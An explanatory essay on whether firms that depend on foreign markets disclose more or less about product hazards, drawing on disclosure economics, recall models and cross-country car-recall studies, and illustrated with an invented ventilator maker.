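# How commercial dependence on foreign markets shapes what firms disclose about safety

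## What foreign-market dependence and safety disclosure mean, and how to test for a link

Foreign-market dependence is how much a firm's present or expected income relies on sales outside its home country, including sales that need a foreign government's permission. Safety disclosure is any statement a firm makes to the public, a regulator, a customer or an investor about its products' hazards, failures or test results. Whether this dependence changes what firms disclose is an open question for car makers, drug companies, food exporters and, more recently, AI companies.

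A firm that earns much of its income in a host market, meaning a foreign country where it sells, might keep quiet about a product defect to protect those sales, since telling that country's regulator could bring a ban. But an aggressive regulator in a host market can also force a firm to disclose things that nobody in its home market, the country where it is based, would have made it admit. Dependence on foreign markets could therefore lead firms to disclose either more or less about safety, and in some industries it may have almost no effect.

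### Measuring dependence

Most people measure dependence on foreign markets as foreign sales divided by total sales, largely because company accounts contain these figures. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments*, which listed companies in much of the world follow, requires a firm to report revenue from its home country and revenue from all foreign countries combined, with a separate figure for any foreign country whose revenue is material. The firm must also disclose if one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, though it can leave out the customer's name. All these figures measure revenue the firm has already earned.

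Aldane, an invented company, makes hospital ventilators and had revenue of $200 million last year, $160 million from buyers at home and $40 million from buyers abroad. Of the home sales, $50 million went to a distributor that ships the machines to clinics overseas. One hospital group in a country called Brava bought $30 million worth. Aldane expects no growth at home but plans to reach $300 million in revenue in three years, including $90 million from Corland, where it sells nothing today and the medical-device agency has not yet licensed the ventilator.

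| Measure of dependence | Aldane |
|---|---|
| Revenue from buyers with a foreign head office | 20% |
| Revenue from machines that end up abroad | 45% |
| Revenue from the largest foreign customer | 15% |
| Share of expected growth that comes from abroad | 100% |
| Share of planned revenue that waits on a foreign licence | 30% |

An investor reading the accounts would find the 20% and the 15%, but neither figure includes anything from Corland, whose government has the most power over Aldane. A researcher who ranked firms by foreign share of revenue would classify Aldane as "mostly domestic" and not think to check what it told Corland.

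Real accounts have the same problem. In its 2026 fiscal year, the chip designer NVIDIA began counting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. In *Segment Information* (2026), the company estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. Foreign sales may also need approval from both governments. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific Chinese customers, but the company reported that it had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

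Business scholars have also criticized the sales ratio. *RIMS*, which proposes a ratio of international market shares instead, finds serious limitations in the sales ratio and two other widely used measures. In *Into the Unknown*, Benito, Castellani and Muraközy describe a chemical maker in Bologna that could export to the United States or build a factory in Atlanta. A count of the countries it serves would be the same either way, although a factory is much harder to abandon and the host government could shut it. Statistics Netherlands' *Export dependence* uses the share of an industry's value added that exports generate instead of sales. This measure also includes suppliers that export nothing themselves but make goods for a firm that does.

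The ideal measure for studying safety disclosure is narrower than any of these. It would show how much money a particular government or buyer could take away from a firm on learning of a particular hazard. Company accounts rarely report this amount, so researchers use proxies. Market-access retaliation is a host government's use of bans, delays or investigations to punish a firm for what it said or did. A firm can fear it even in a country where it has not yet sold anything.

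### Who gets told, and who has to be

A firm can disclose safety information to one audience and withhold it from another. Aldane has five audiences, which the law treats differently: the public, its home regulator, the regulators of its host markets, the hospitals that bought its machines, and its investors.

US law goes furthest towards equal treatment for investors. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, stopped managers from giving news to a select group, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (2022). The regulation does not require anyone to give hospitals in two countries the same warning. For the public, Chinese rules on consumer goods require recall information to appear in a well-known, easy-to-find publication, according to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) in *Product Liability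 and Safety 2026*.

Some countries have a foreign-recall reporting rule, which requires a firm to tell one country's regulator about recalls it makes in another. The American rule for cars stems from the TREAD Act, a road-safety law. NHTSA (2001), the US car-safety regulator, proposed a reporting duty to implement it. A manufacturer has five working days to tell the agency about a safety recall abroad if it sells an identical or substantially similar vehicle in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the same deadline when a foreign government orders the recall, counted from the government's written notice.

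The distinction between "required" and "voluntary" disclosure is less clear than it sounds. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) examined ten sets of recall data in *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* and found that regulators seldom use their power to compel recalls. NHTSA classed 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and late 2021 as "influenced". At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "mandated" and "influenced" recalls together made up 0.34% of recalls between 2002 and 2020. So a firm usually has a legal duty to report a dangerous defect, but considerable freedom over when it concludes that it has one.

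That freedom shows up in the notification lag, the time between a firm's learning of a hazard or incident and its telling a given party. In an example from Astvansh and colleagues, Toyota became aware of a wiring defect in Prius cars in February 2018, decided on August 30 to recall nearly a million of them, and notified NHTSA in September. The lag is about seven months if counted from awareness, but only days or weeks if counted from the decision. Under the U.S. rule on reporting foreign recalls, as reproduced by FindLaw, the deadline starts to run only when the manufacturer "determines" to conduct the recall, so a slow internal investigation does not breach it.

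Even a disclosure required by law may reach almost nobody. Firms often announce a recall only in the regulator's database, and Astvansh and colleagues found about four distinct recall articles a year in the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Five distortions

Suppose Aldane's engineers find that a valve in the ventilator can stick in humid air. The firm could distort what others learn in five ways:

- Silence: Aldane fixes the valve in new machines and tells nobody about the old ones.
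- Delay: it reports the fault to Brava's regulator, eight months after the engineers' memo.
- Selective disclosure (telling one audience or country about a hazard while withholding it from another): it warns hospitals at home and leaves out the ones in Brava.
- Softened wording: it writes to Brava's hospitals about an "optional performance update".
- Not testing: it cancels the humidity trial before applying for Corland's licence, so that there is no result to report.

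Recall databases are fairly good for detecting delay and selective disclosure, since both leave dated records. Softened wording takes more work to detect because someone has to read the letters and official terms are inconsistent. The FDA alone uses "recall", "correction" and "market withdrawal" for events that look much alike, and staff of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency told Astvansh and colleagues that "recall" seems to be the term the trade likes least. Anyone comparing countries therefore has to match cases by defect rather than by label. Not testing is the hardest of the five to study, because from outside, a firm that avoided finding out looks just like a firm that had no reason to suspect anything.

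### How foreign sales could make a firm reveal more

The opposite hypothesis is that dependence on foreign markets leads firms to disclose more. A firm that depends on a foreign market has to meet its gatekeepers' demands, which sometimes include candour. A hospital group in Brava can refuse to buy until it sees the test results, and Corland's agency can make the humidity trial a condition of the licence. Selling in more countries also exposes a product to more climates, journalists and accident investigators. This raises the detection probability, the chance that a concealed hazard comes to light without the firm's help, and so reduces the value of concealing it. Disclosure in one country can also affect sales, liability or detection in another. This effect is called cross-market spillover, and foreign-recall reporting rules exist to produce it.

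In August 2026, Chinese regulators ordered car makers to file recall plans for any defects they found in self-audits, according to a Reuters report carried in Jalopnik's *China Pushes For Recalls To Keep Car Quality Up*. Tesla and eight Chinese electric-vehicle makers had announced fixes six days earlier. Door releases and door handles had also raised concern in the United States and Europe, but authorities there had yet to act, Reuters reported. The Chinese recall did not cover cars in Europe with the same interior layout, according to newmobility.news. Chinese regulators thus obtained more from Tesla than its home regulator had, but only for drivers in China, so evidence that a firm reveals more in one market does not show that it reveals more to everyone.

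Publicity, like law, can push firms to disclose safety problems. Gardner Business Media's *Car recalls in China rare for domestic brands* describes foreign brands as apparently eager to announce recalls in China to get ahead of bad press, after state television attacked them in 2015 for overcharging on repairs.

If both hypotheses hold in different places, the average effect of foreign revenue on disclosure across all firms could be near zero even though the effect in particular countries is large. So one has to ask which host market a firm depends on, and whether firms there are punished for the defect or for hiding it.

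### Four explanations for one silence

Suppose Aldane warned hospitals at home in March and hospitals in Brava in November. The obvious explanation is that it was protecting $30 million of sales, but there are three others.

Brava's rules may be weak. If no law there requires a warning and no agency checks, a firm with little to lose in Brava would also be slow to issue one. *Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024), a preliminary paper on car recalls from 2004 to 2020, suggests how much weak rules could explain. It finds that manufacturers recalled in China only 12% to 13% of the defective models reported in the United States. The rate was above 74% between 2008 and 2016 in Taiwan, a far smaller market where firms must extend applicable foreign recalls to local cars. This comparison can't settle whether China's size made firms disclose less, but it shows that a large gap between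 countries isn't evidence of a revenue motive until researchers account for differences in the rules.

Or Aldane may hide bad news everywhere, as many managers seem to. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers withhold bad news but let good news out early, share prices should fall more on bad news than they rise on good news, and they found that pattern. Later studies disagree about how common this behavior is, partly because outsiders can't see what managers privately know. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used data on short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. They took the part of short interest that other factors don't explain as a proxy for hidden bad news, and found that firms disclosed less bad news when it was higher. These studies cover news that moves share prices, which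 a sticking valve may or may not do. Still, they provide a baseline for reticence unrelated to foreign customers.

The last rival explanation is that the firm did not yet understand the problem. Aldane may have known in March that one valve had stuck, and learned only in October that Brava's climate was the cause. Toyota's six months between awareness and decision could have been stalling or engineering work, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

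Several of these explanations can also apply at once. A firm might disclose little by habit, less where rules are weak, and least where a large contract is up for renewal. The realistic aim is to find out whether revenue helps explain disclosure after accounting for the other three.

### Four tests

The revenue test is whether firms disclose less as the revenue at stake rises. A general habit of secrecy would not produce that pattern. *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies* (Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder, 2014) found a close parallel in finance, at the point after a stock-market flotation when early shareholders become free to sell. Managers delayed bad news for longer where those shareholders had more to gain from selling. Foreign sales are harder to interpret because large markets tend to have larger regulators and a busier press, which push firms towards disclosure. If disclosure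 does not change with revenue, revenue may have no effect, or this pressure may be offsetting it.

The lag test compares the foreign lag with the domestic lag for a similar event. If Aldane is slow everywhere or lacked the facts, the lag should be similar in both countries. Ford recalled sport-utility vehicles with a 1.6-litre engine in the United States over a fire risk, but KSL reported that it had still not recalled them in Europe and Brazil two years later. Such a gap makes general secrecy and ignorance less likely explanations, provided that the cars and conditions are alike. It does little to show whether revenue or weak rules caused the delay, since both predict a longer lag abroad.

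In the documents test, researchers look for memos, emails or minutes that name the foreign market as the reason for withholding safety information. This is the only one of the four tests that gives direct evidence of motive, and it may be the only one that works for a cancelled trial. But outsiders mostly see such documents after a lawsuit or an official investigation, so the sample consists mostly of firms that were caught. A worried email from one sales manager is also not enough to show what the company decided.

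The rule-change test compares disclosure before and after a rule changes, over a period when revenue stays about the same. If a country starts to require foreign-recall reports in January and firms disclose more by March, the rule is probably the cause, because their sales there have barely changed. Geng and Shi study a 2012 Chinese reform that made car makers report their foreign recalls to Chinese regulators, and find that the gap with the United States narrowed significantly afterwards. This is good evidence that weak rules had contributed to the gap. It is weaker evidence against a revenue motive than it appears, because even a firm that was hiding defects to protect its sales will disclose more under a strict enough rule, since hiding them becomes harder while the revenue at stake stays the same.

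A rule can also change how firms withhold information without changing how much they withhold. Terry College's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports research finding that managers still delayed bad news after Regulation Fair Disclosure, but gave more of their earnings forecasts as ranges and fewer as single figures. Earlier researchers who missed this change had overstated how well the rule worked. A study that counts only whether Aldane wrote to Brava's hospitals would similarly overstate disclosure if the letter was about an optional performance update.

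## Economic models of when a firm reveals a hazard

Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, a firm gains nothing by hiding a hazard, even if no law requires disclosure, because buyers treat silence as bad news. In practice firms do hide hazards, so economists have since mostly studied which of those conditions fail. A large foreign market can cause several of them to fail.

### How silence can give a firm away

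Suppose five firms make ventilators with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each firm knows its own rate and can prove it. Buyers know the five rates but not which firm has which, and they will pay $1,000 less for a machine for each percentage point of failure they expect. If all five firms keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 3%. The 1% firm can charge $2,000 more by publishing its rate, so it does. The average among the four silent firms is now 3.5%, which makes it worthwhile for the 2% firm to publish too. The 3% and 4% firms then publish for the same reason. Only the 5% firm stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate. Economists call this unravelling.

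Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that full disclosure doesn't require competition. He imagined a single seller whose boxes hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, so the seller might as well tell the whole truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can leave out data on his product but can't misreport it. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and noted that the same kind of model fits a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator.

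If buyers assumed the worst whenever a firm said nothing about a hazard, recall laws would be unnecessary and foreign sales would have no effect on disclosure. A firm with a large market abroad would have more to lose from bad news, but it would lose just as much by staying silent.

However, the assumptions are demanding. The seller must know the product's quality, buyers must know that the seller knows it, and anyone must be able to check a statement at almost no cost. Milgrom acknowledged this. The buyer in his model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which a hospital buying ventilators cannot do.

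Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. If Aldane had forty test results and Corland's licensing officer had time to read ten, Aldane would send its ten best. A suspicious officer would reasonably assume that the other thirty were no better than the worst of the ten, but she still would not know that the valve sticks in humid air.

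### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. In a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, a manager releases news only if it is good enough to justify the cost. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be (summarized in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose publishing a failure rate costs the ventilator makers $1,200 per machine. The 1% and 2% firms still publish. The 3% firm would gain only $1,000 per machine, because buyers now assume that silent firms have an average failure rate of 4%. It therefore stays silent alongside the 4% and 5% firms, and buyers can no longer tell which of the three makes the safest ventilator.

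The usual interpretation of this cost is that disclosure helps competitors. Foreign sales could add to it, for instance if Corland's agency asked for detailed test methods and Aldane feared that a local rival would get them. Every firm that discloses bears the cost, however safe its product, so some fairly safe firms stay silent, which makes it harder to tell which silent firms are dangerous.

Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that the cost of disclosure could also fall as information ages, which would lower the threshold for disclosing it and might explain why firms report some figures late. A firm with a licence pending abroad might face a cost that falls in this way. Its notification lag would then end soon after the licensing decision, regardless of the state of its engineering work.

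*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use. The one more relevant to hazards is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information to withhold. A firm that hides a bad test result then looks the same as one that never ran the test.

Buyers' uncertainty about whether a firm has tested its product can protect a firm that hides a bad result. Suppose the expected harm from a ventilator is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100, and buyers know that half of all makers have tested their machines, but not which half. To be correct on average, buyers must estimate the harm from a silent maker's machine at about $59. This is a weighted average of the untested machines, which average $50, and the machines with hidden bad results, which average about $79. So a maker whose test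 showed $58 publishes the result, and a maker whose test showed $60 does not. About 41% of the makers that tested stay silent. If buyers knew that 90% of makers had tested, their estimate for a silent maker's machine would rise to $76, and only 24% of the makers that tested would stay silent.

What buyers know about a firm's safety tests could easily differ between countries. Hospitals near Aldane's factory may hear from its engineers that a humidity trial took place, while hospitals in Brava do not know about it. Aldane could then disclose more at home because its silence is more suspicious there, even if it earned the same amount in both places.

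Unravelling also needs buyers who treat silence as a bad sign, and many buyers don't think about hazards at all. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose as the share of unaware consumers grows. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* adds that even a small group of optimists, who always buy as if the product were very safe, weakens the incentive to disclose.

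*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that consumers can't directly evaluate the safety of complex machine-learning models, much as they can't evaluate aviation software, and so can't adjust what they pay to reflect it. The paper also points out that safety failures can hurt people who never bought the product, such as pedestrians hit by a car with bad brakes. Buyers have less reason to penalize a firm for not disclosing a danger to other people.

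### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that requiring firms to disclose whatever they know could leave the public knowing less, because a firm that must publish bad results has less reason to run tests.

In one economic model, each firm decides whether to pay for a test that reveals its product's expected harm. Testing is worth more to the firm if disclosure is voluntary, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, whereas under compulsory disclosure it must publish either. Voluntary disclosure also gives firms another reason to test, because buyers suspect untested firms of hiding a bad result. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers correctly conclude that a firm that publishes no result doesn't know its product's expected harm, and they treat the product as average.

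A test can be worth much more to a maker under the voluntary rule than under the compulsory one. Suppose the ventilator makers whose machines do between $0 and $100 of harm each face a straight-line demand curve, as in Polinsky and Shavell's appendix. In this example, the keenest buyer would pay $200 above production cost for a harmless machine, and each extra sale requires a price cut of one cent. If half of all makers test under the voluntary rule, a test is worth about $138,000 to a maker, compared with about $21,000 under the compulsory rule. A maker would therefore run a $100,000 humidity trial only if it were free to withhold the result.

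In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers are better off under compulsory disclosure for any given amount of testing. But more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, and some of them find good news and publish it. Either effect can be larger, so either rule can be better, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

One reply to Polinsky and Shavell's argument is that governments could regulate testing as well as disclosure. They accept that if a government could perfectly control which tests firms run, it should also make firms publish the results, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing this well. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Still, Aldane could not skip a humidity trial that Corland's licence required.

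Another reply is strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so in the basic model compulsory disclosure makes no difference. If users can also protect themselves, for instance by keeping ventilators in dry rooms, a strictly liable firm wants to warn them, since it pays when they get hurt. This reply is weaker across borders. A hospital in Brava that can't realistically sue Aldane gets no compensation, and because Aldane doesn't have to pay for the harm, the hospital gets no warning either.

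Compulsory disclosure also depends on the government being able to find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell justify assuming that it can by pointing to subpoenas and testimony under oath. If a host government cannot use those powers abroad, disclosure may be voluntary in practice even where its law requires it.

### Recalling or concealing

The models discussed so far concern what a firm tells buyers before a sale. In their study of car recalls, Geng and Shi model what a firm does after selling a defective product. They adapted their model from an earlier one by Cho and colleagues, but treated the regulator's behaviour as fixed.

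A car maker knows that a model has a defect. If it recalls the cars, it loses some sales and pays for the repairs. Call the total *S*. If it conceals the defect, a regulator or the drivers may still discover it. Call the chance of this *q*, the detection probability. After discovery the firm bears the lost sales and the repairs anyway, plus a penalty, *K*. So:

- cost of revealing = *S*
- expected cost of concealing = *q*(*S* + *K*)

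The firm conceals when *q*(*S* + *K*) is less than *S*, or equivalently when *q* is below *S*/(*S* + *K*). It weighs the chance of escaping *S* against the risk of paying *K*.

Geng and Shi write that buyers who discover a cover-up cut their purchases by more than they would for the defect alone, but their equation gives the same loss of sales whether the firm discloses the defect or is caught hiding it. This is easy to fix by counting the extra loss in *K*, which then includes every consequence of getting caught that disclosure would have avoided.

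If *S* is $50 million and *K* is $100 million, the firm conceals when the detection probability is below one third. If it sells four times as many cars, *S* rises to $200 million.

| Market | *S* | *K* | Conceals if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small market | 50 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Four times the sales, same penalty | 200 | 100 | 2/3 |
| Four times the sales, four times the penalty | 200 | 400 | 1/3 |

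If a defect had an even chance of being discovered, the firm would recall the product in the small market but conceal the defect in the large one, unless the penalty were also larger there. This is the case for setting fines as a share of turnover. China's first car-recall rules, from 2004, set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, which Geng and Shi note was less than the price of a car. With *K* that small, the threshold is close to one, and a firm would conceal almost any defect it had a chance of hiding.

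Fining a firm based on its worldwide sales gives small countries more leverage than fining it based on local sales, which keeps the threshold probability of detection the same in every country. If the small market in the table could fine the firm $500 million based on its worldwide sales, the firm would conceal the hazard only if the probability of detection were below 1/11.

In the model, if buyers react more strongly to recalls, *S* rises and the firm becomes more likely to conceal the defect. Geng and Shi describe an exception in which stronger reactions encourage recalls, but it requires *q* to be greater than one, which is impossible for a probability. The error arises because they add the regulator's chance of finding the defect to the drivers' chance, as if the two never found the same one. Greater harm, however, can make concealment either more or less likely. It raises *S*, but it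 also raises *q* because drivers are more likely to notice a dangerous defect.

The effect of foreign sales is similarly ambiguous, because the closer scrutiny in a large market may raise *q* along with *S*. The table holds *q* fixed, which is the assumption most favorable to the revenue motive.

Firms can also put off the decision. Mao, Dong and Lee, in *Before It's Too Late*, modelled the timing of recalls and found that a firm will consider delaying when media coverage of the recall would hurt sales more and when its profit margin is high relative to the recall's cost. Such a firm also puts less effort into investigating the defect. They found supporting evidence in car industry data. If they are right, when slow engineering work causes a long notification lag, the firm may have chosen to work slowly.

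### When news travels between markets

Now suppose the firm sells the same product in two countries, A and B, and considers them together. In A, *S* is 50, *K* is 100 and the detection probability is 0.5. In B, *S* is 200, *K* is 100 and the detection probability is only 0.1, but it rises to 0.6 if the hazard becomes known in A.

If the firm sold only in A, it would reveal the hazard there, because disclosure costs 50 and silence costs 0.5 × 150 = 75. When it also sells in B, the costs are as follows:

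| Choice | Expected cost in A | Expected cost in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in both | 75 | 105 | 180 |
| Tell A only | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Tell both | 50 | 200 | 250 |

If the firm stays silent, its expected cost in B is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 30 = 105. There is a 0.5 chance that someone in A discovers the hazard, which makes the expected cost in B 0.6 × 300 = 180. Otherwise, it is 0.1 × 300 = 30. Telling only B would cost at least 275. The firm therefore tells nobody, and people in A remain in danger because of its sales in B.

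A researcher who looked only at A would struggle to explain why the firm says nothing there despite having little revenue in that market and a good chance of getting caught. If A is the home market, dependence on foreign markets has reduced safety disclosure at home.

The result depends on news of a disclosure in A reaching B. If a disclosure in A had no effect on detection in B, the firm would tell only A, at a cost of 80. It switches to complete silence when news from A raises the probability of detection in B above about 0.27. Li and colleagues found something similar in their model of unaware consumers, in which a firm better able to keep some consumers uninformed disclosed more to the others. Selective disclosure is unfair to the people left out, but preventing it can lead a firm to tell no one.

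This is a problem for foreign-recall reporting rules. Suppose B requires the firm to report any recall in A, and the firm obeys, so it can no longer tell only A. Telling both still costs 250. Silence now costs 240, since any discovery in A is certain to reach B, so the firm still tells nobody. But if B also raises its penalty from 100 to 120, the cost of silence rises to 251, and the firm tells both. A reporting rule may therefore need to be paired with a reasonably large fine.

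Spillover can also favour disclosure. Suppose B has a vigilant regulator, with a detection probability of 0.7, and the firm also sells in a small country, C, where *S* is 50 and *K* is 100. The detection probability in C is 0.2, rising to 0.5 if the hazard becomes known in B. If the firm sold only in C, it would stay silent, because silence would cost 30 and disclosure 50. When it sells in both countries, silence in both costs about 272, disclosing only in B costs 275 and disclosing in both costs 250, so its business in B leads it to disclose in C.

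### Talking to two audiences at once

In all of these models the firm either produces evidence or says nothing, but firms often make safety statements that nobody can check. For example, a firm may tell a regulator that it has "no reason to believe" there is a wider problem. Economists call costless, unverifiable statements cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when listeners should believe them.

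In one model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and each of two listeners then chooses an action. A listener should believe the speaker only if the speaker gains from being believed when telling the truth, whichever of the two things is true. When the speaker addresses both listeners in public, credibility depends on the sum of the speaker's gains and losses across the two.

Suppose a manufacturer, Aldane, sells a valve to hospitals at home and in a foreign country, Brava. If the valve is safe, Aldane always gains from being believed. If it is dangerous, warning hospitals at home saves Aldane $80 million because lawsuits there are expensive, while warning hospitals in Brava loses it $30 million in sales and avoids few lawsuits. If Aldane speaks to each group privately, only the hospitals at home can believe it, because it would tell Brava's hospitals the valve was safe in either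 case. If it speaks to both publicly, it would warn them of a danger, since doing so gains it a net $50 million. Brava's hospitals can then believe Aldane when it says the valve is safe, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline.

If Aldane's business in Brava grew until a warning there would cost it $200 million, a public warning would lose it $120 million overall, so Aldane would say publicly that the valve was safe even if it wasn't. Hospitals at home could then no longer trust its public statements, though they could still trust a letter that was sure to stay private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

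There are three other cases. In two of them, neither audience can believe the firm in private. Its public statements may then be worthless too, or they may become credible because the firm is tempted to lie to the two audiences in opposite directions. For example, Aldane might want hospitals to think that the valve is safe and the valve's supplier to think that it is defective and pay compensation, but it can't claim both in public. In the third case, both audiences can believe the firm in private, and they can also believe it in public if there are only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third possible truth and found cases in which both audiences could believe private statements but neither could believe public ones.

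Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. The experiment compared how players behaved with one listener and with two, in ten pairings that covered all five cases. Speakers changed their behaviour as predicted in all ten, and listeners in eight. Listeners tended to focus on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignore the other listener, though they improved with practice. Students playing for a few dollars are very different from car executives, but it seems plausible that regulators would make the same mistake. An agency that doesn't know how much a firm earns in another country can't judge how far to trust the firm's public statements.

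### Retaliation, reporting laws, sales units and large customers

Four further pressures are easiest to understand through their effects on *S*, *K* or *q*. The analysis below is based on Geng and Shi's model and uses invented numbers.

Whether market-access retaliation discourages a firm from disclosing a hazard depends on what the host government is punishing. Suppose *S* is 50, *K* is 100, and retaliation can do another 60 of damage.

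| What the host government punishes | Cost of telling | Cost if caught | Conceals if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| The hazard, however it comes to light | 110 | 210 | 52% |
| Telling people | 110 | 150 | 73% |
| Hiding the hazard | 50 | 210 | 24% |

A government that punishes firms for warning the public, to avoid embarrassment, gets much less disclosure than one that punishes cover-ups. A foreign government can also retaliate for what a firm says at home, so a firm that warns people there risks losing its sales in the foreign market. A firm with no sales in that market could ignore the threat.

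Reporting laws can determine which regulator a firm tells first, even when the firm has no revenue motive. If Brava required notice within two days and Aldane's home country allowed a month, a firm that always used the full time would tell Brava first. Laws also affect how much a firm reports. China's 2004 rules did not specifically require car makers to report their recalls abroad, and according to Geng and Shi, most foreign makers did not report them. Dependence still matters, because a firm can escape a host country's law by not selling there, but this becomes less realistic the more it earns in that market.

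The person in a firm who decides whether to send a warning may not bear the full consequences. Suppose Aldane's regional sales manager controls which warnings hospitals in Brava receive. Lost sales reduce her bonus, but a fine falls mostly on head office. If she counts all of *S* but only a tenth of *K*, she conceals whenever the detection probability is below 50/60, or 83%, whereas head office would conceal only below 33%. She may also keep the matter from head office, in which case the firm's notification lag reflects her incentives and not a decision by senior management.

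Large customers, by contrast, can push a firm to disclose sooner. A hospital group that buys $30 million worth of ventilators can ask for a contract that requires Aldane to warn it of defects within days, and it can leave if Aldane doesn't. If an early warning costs Aldane $2 million in repairs and discounts, and getting caught hiding the defect would cost $32 million, Aldane would conceal it only if the probability of detection were below about 6%. Small clinics lack this leverage, so they may hear months later. If the large customers are abroad, dependence on foreign markets means that some foreign customers get earlier warnings, while possibly no one at home does. The firm will usually want these customers to keep the warning confidential, since each additional person who knows makes detection more likely everywhere else.

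### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is costly | Firms hide moderate hazards as well as severe ones, and speak once the cost has passed, for instance after a licensing decision |
| Outsiders can't tell what the firm knows | Firms disclose more where buyers know that a test took place |
| Compulsory disclosure discourages testing | After a disclosure rule begins, firms run fewer optional tests and the same number of required ones |
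| Revenue outweighs the penalty | Firms disclose less where they sell more, but only if penalties don't grow with sales |
| News travels between markets | What a firm says in a small market depends on its sales in a larger one, and on how easily news gets from one to the other |
| One statement reaches two audiences | As the foreign stake grows, firms replace public warnings at home with private ones |
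| Host governments retaliate | Firms go quiet after a government punishes someone for speaking, and open up after it punishes a cover-up |
| Laws set the reporting order | All the firms that a law covers change their order of notice when it takes effect, whatever they earn there |
| Sales units control warnings | Firms with similar revenue differ according to who has to approve a warning |
| Large customers bargain for notice | Bigger buyers hear earlier, within a country as well as between countries |

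Some of these predictions are hard to separate. A late warning in a large foreign market could mean that head office was protecting revenue or that a sales manager was protecting her bonus, and distinguishing the two would require the documents test. A late warning at home is more informative. If a firm is slower to warn its home market when it has more at stake abroad, the ordinary trade-off between local sales and local penalties can't explain the delay, but spillover or retaliation for what the firm says at home could.

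## Recalls and medicine labels compared across countries

Comparing what a firm told two countries about the same product helps to rule out general secrecy as the reason it withheld safety information. It can't easily show whether the firm disclosed less in one country because of the revenue it earned there or because the rules were weaker. Researchers have mostly made these comparisons for cars and medicines, and journalists have made them for medical implants.

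### Matching cars sold in China and the United States

Geng and Shi listed 6,033 car models on sale in China between 2004 and 2020, counting each combination of brand, series and model year, such as the 2015 Toyota Camry, as one model. They looked for a matching American model for each, then added both countries' recall records. The Chinese records contained 1,574 recall announcements.

For each model and year, the researchers recorded whether the model was recalled in China and whether its American twin had been recalled within the past year. They then estimated how much more likely a Chinese recall was after an American one, compared with the same model in other years and other models in the same year. They kept Chinese models without an American twin in the data to show the general trend.

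A recall in the United States raised the chance of one in China by 13.5 percentage points, or by 12.4 points when the estimate allowed each model its own trend over time. This figure is a difference between two probabilities, although Geng and Shi describe it as the share of defective models that firms also recalled in China. Their averages imply that a model had about a 5% chance of a Chinese recall in an ordinary year and about an 18% chance in a year that followed an American recall.

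The simple share is higher. Geng and Shi also sorted American recalls by the faulty part and counted how many of the models were recalled in China as well:

| Part recalled in the United States | Model also recalled in China | Recalled in China for the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags | 39% | 30% |
| Engine | 38% | 24% |
| Service brakes | 39% | 16% |
| Seat belts | 35% | 10% |
| Electrical system | 41% | 7% |
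| Structure | 32% | 5% |

The last column is the most relevant to a Chinese driver, because a headlight recall doesn't fix a seat belt that might fail. The regression, however, counts any Chinese recall of the model, whatever the fault, so in this respect it overstates how often firms followed up an American recall.

The choice of share also affects the comparison with Taiwan, which has a rule on following foreign recalls. The Taiwanese figure of more than 74% is described as a joint recall rate, so it should be compared with the middle column, not with 13.5. The gap is still wide, but Geng and Shi don't give a source for the Taiwanese figure. They also treat Taiwan's legal system as similar to mainland China's apart from this rule. That assumption is generous, because the two places have separate courts, regulators and newspapers.

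Some of the recalls that appear to be missing in China were probably late. In Geng and Shi's year-by-year estimates, a Chinese recall remained more likely for about two years after an American one, but their main estimate covers only the first year. A firm that told Chinese drivers after eighteen months is therefore counted the same way as one that never told them.

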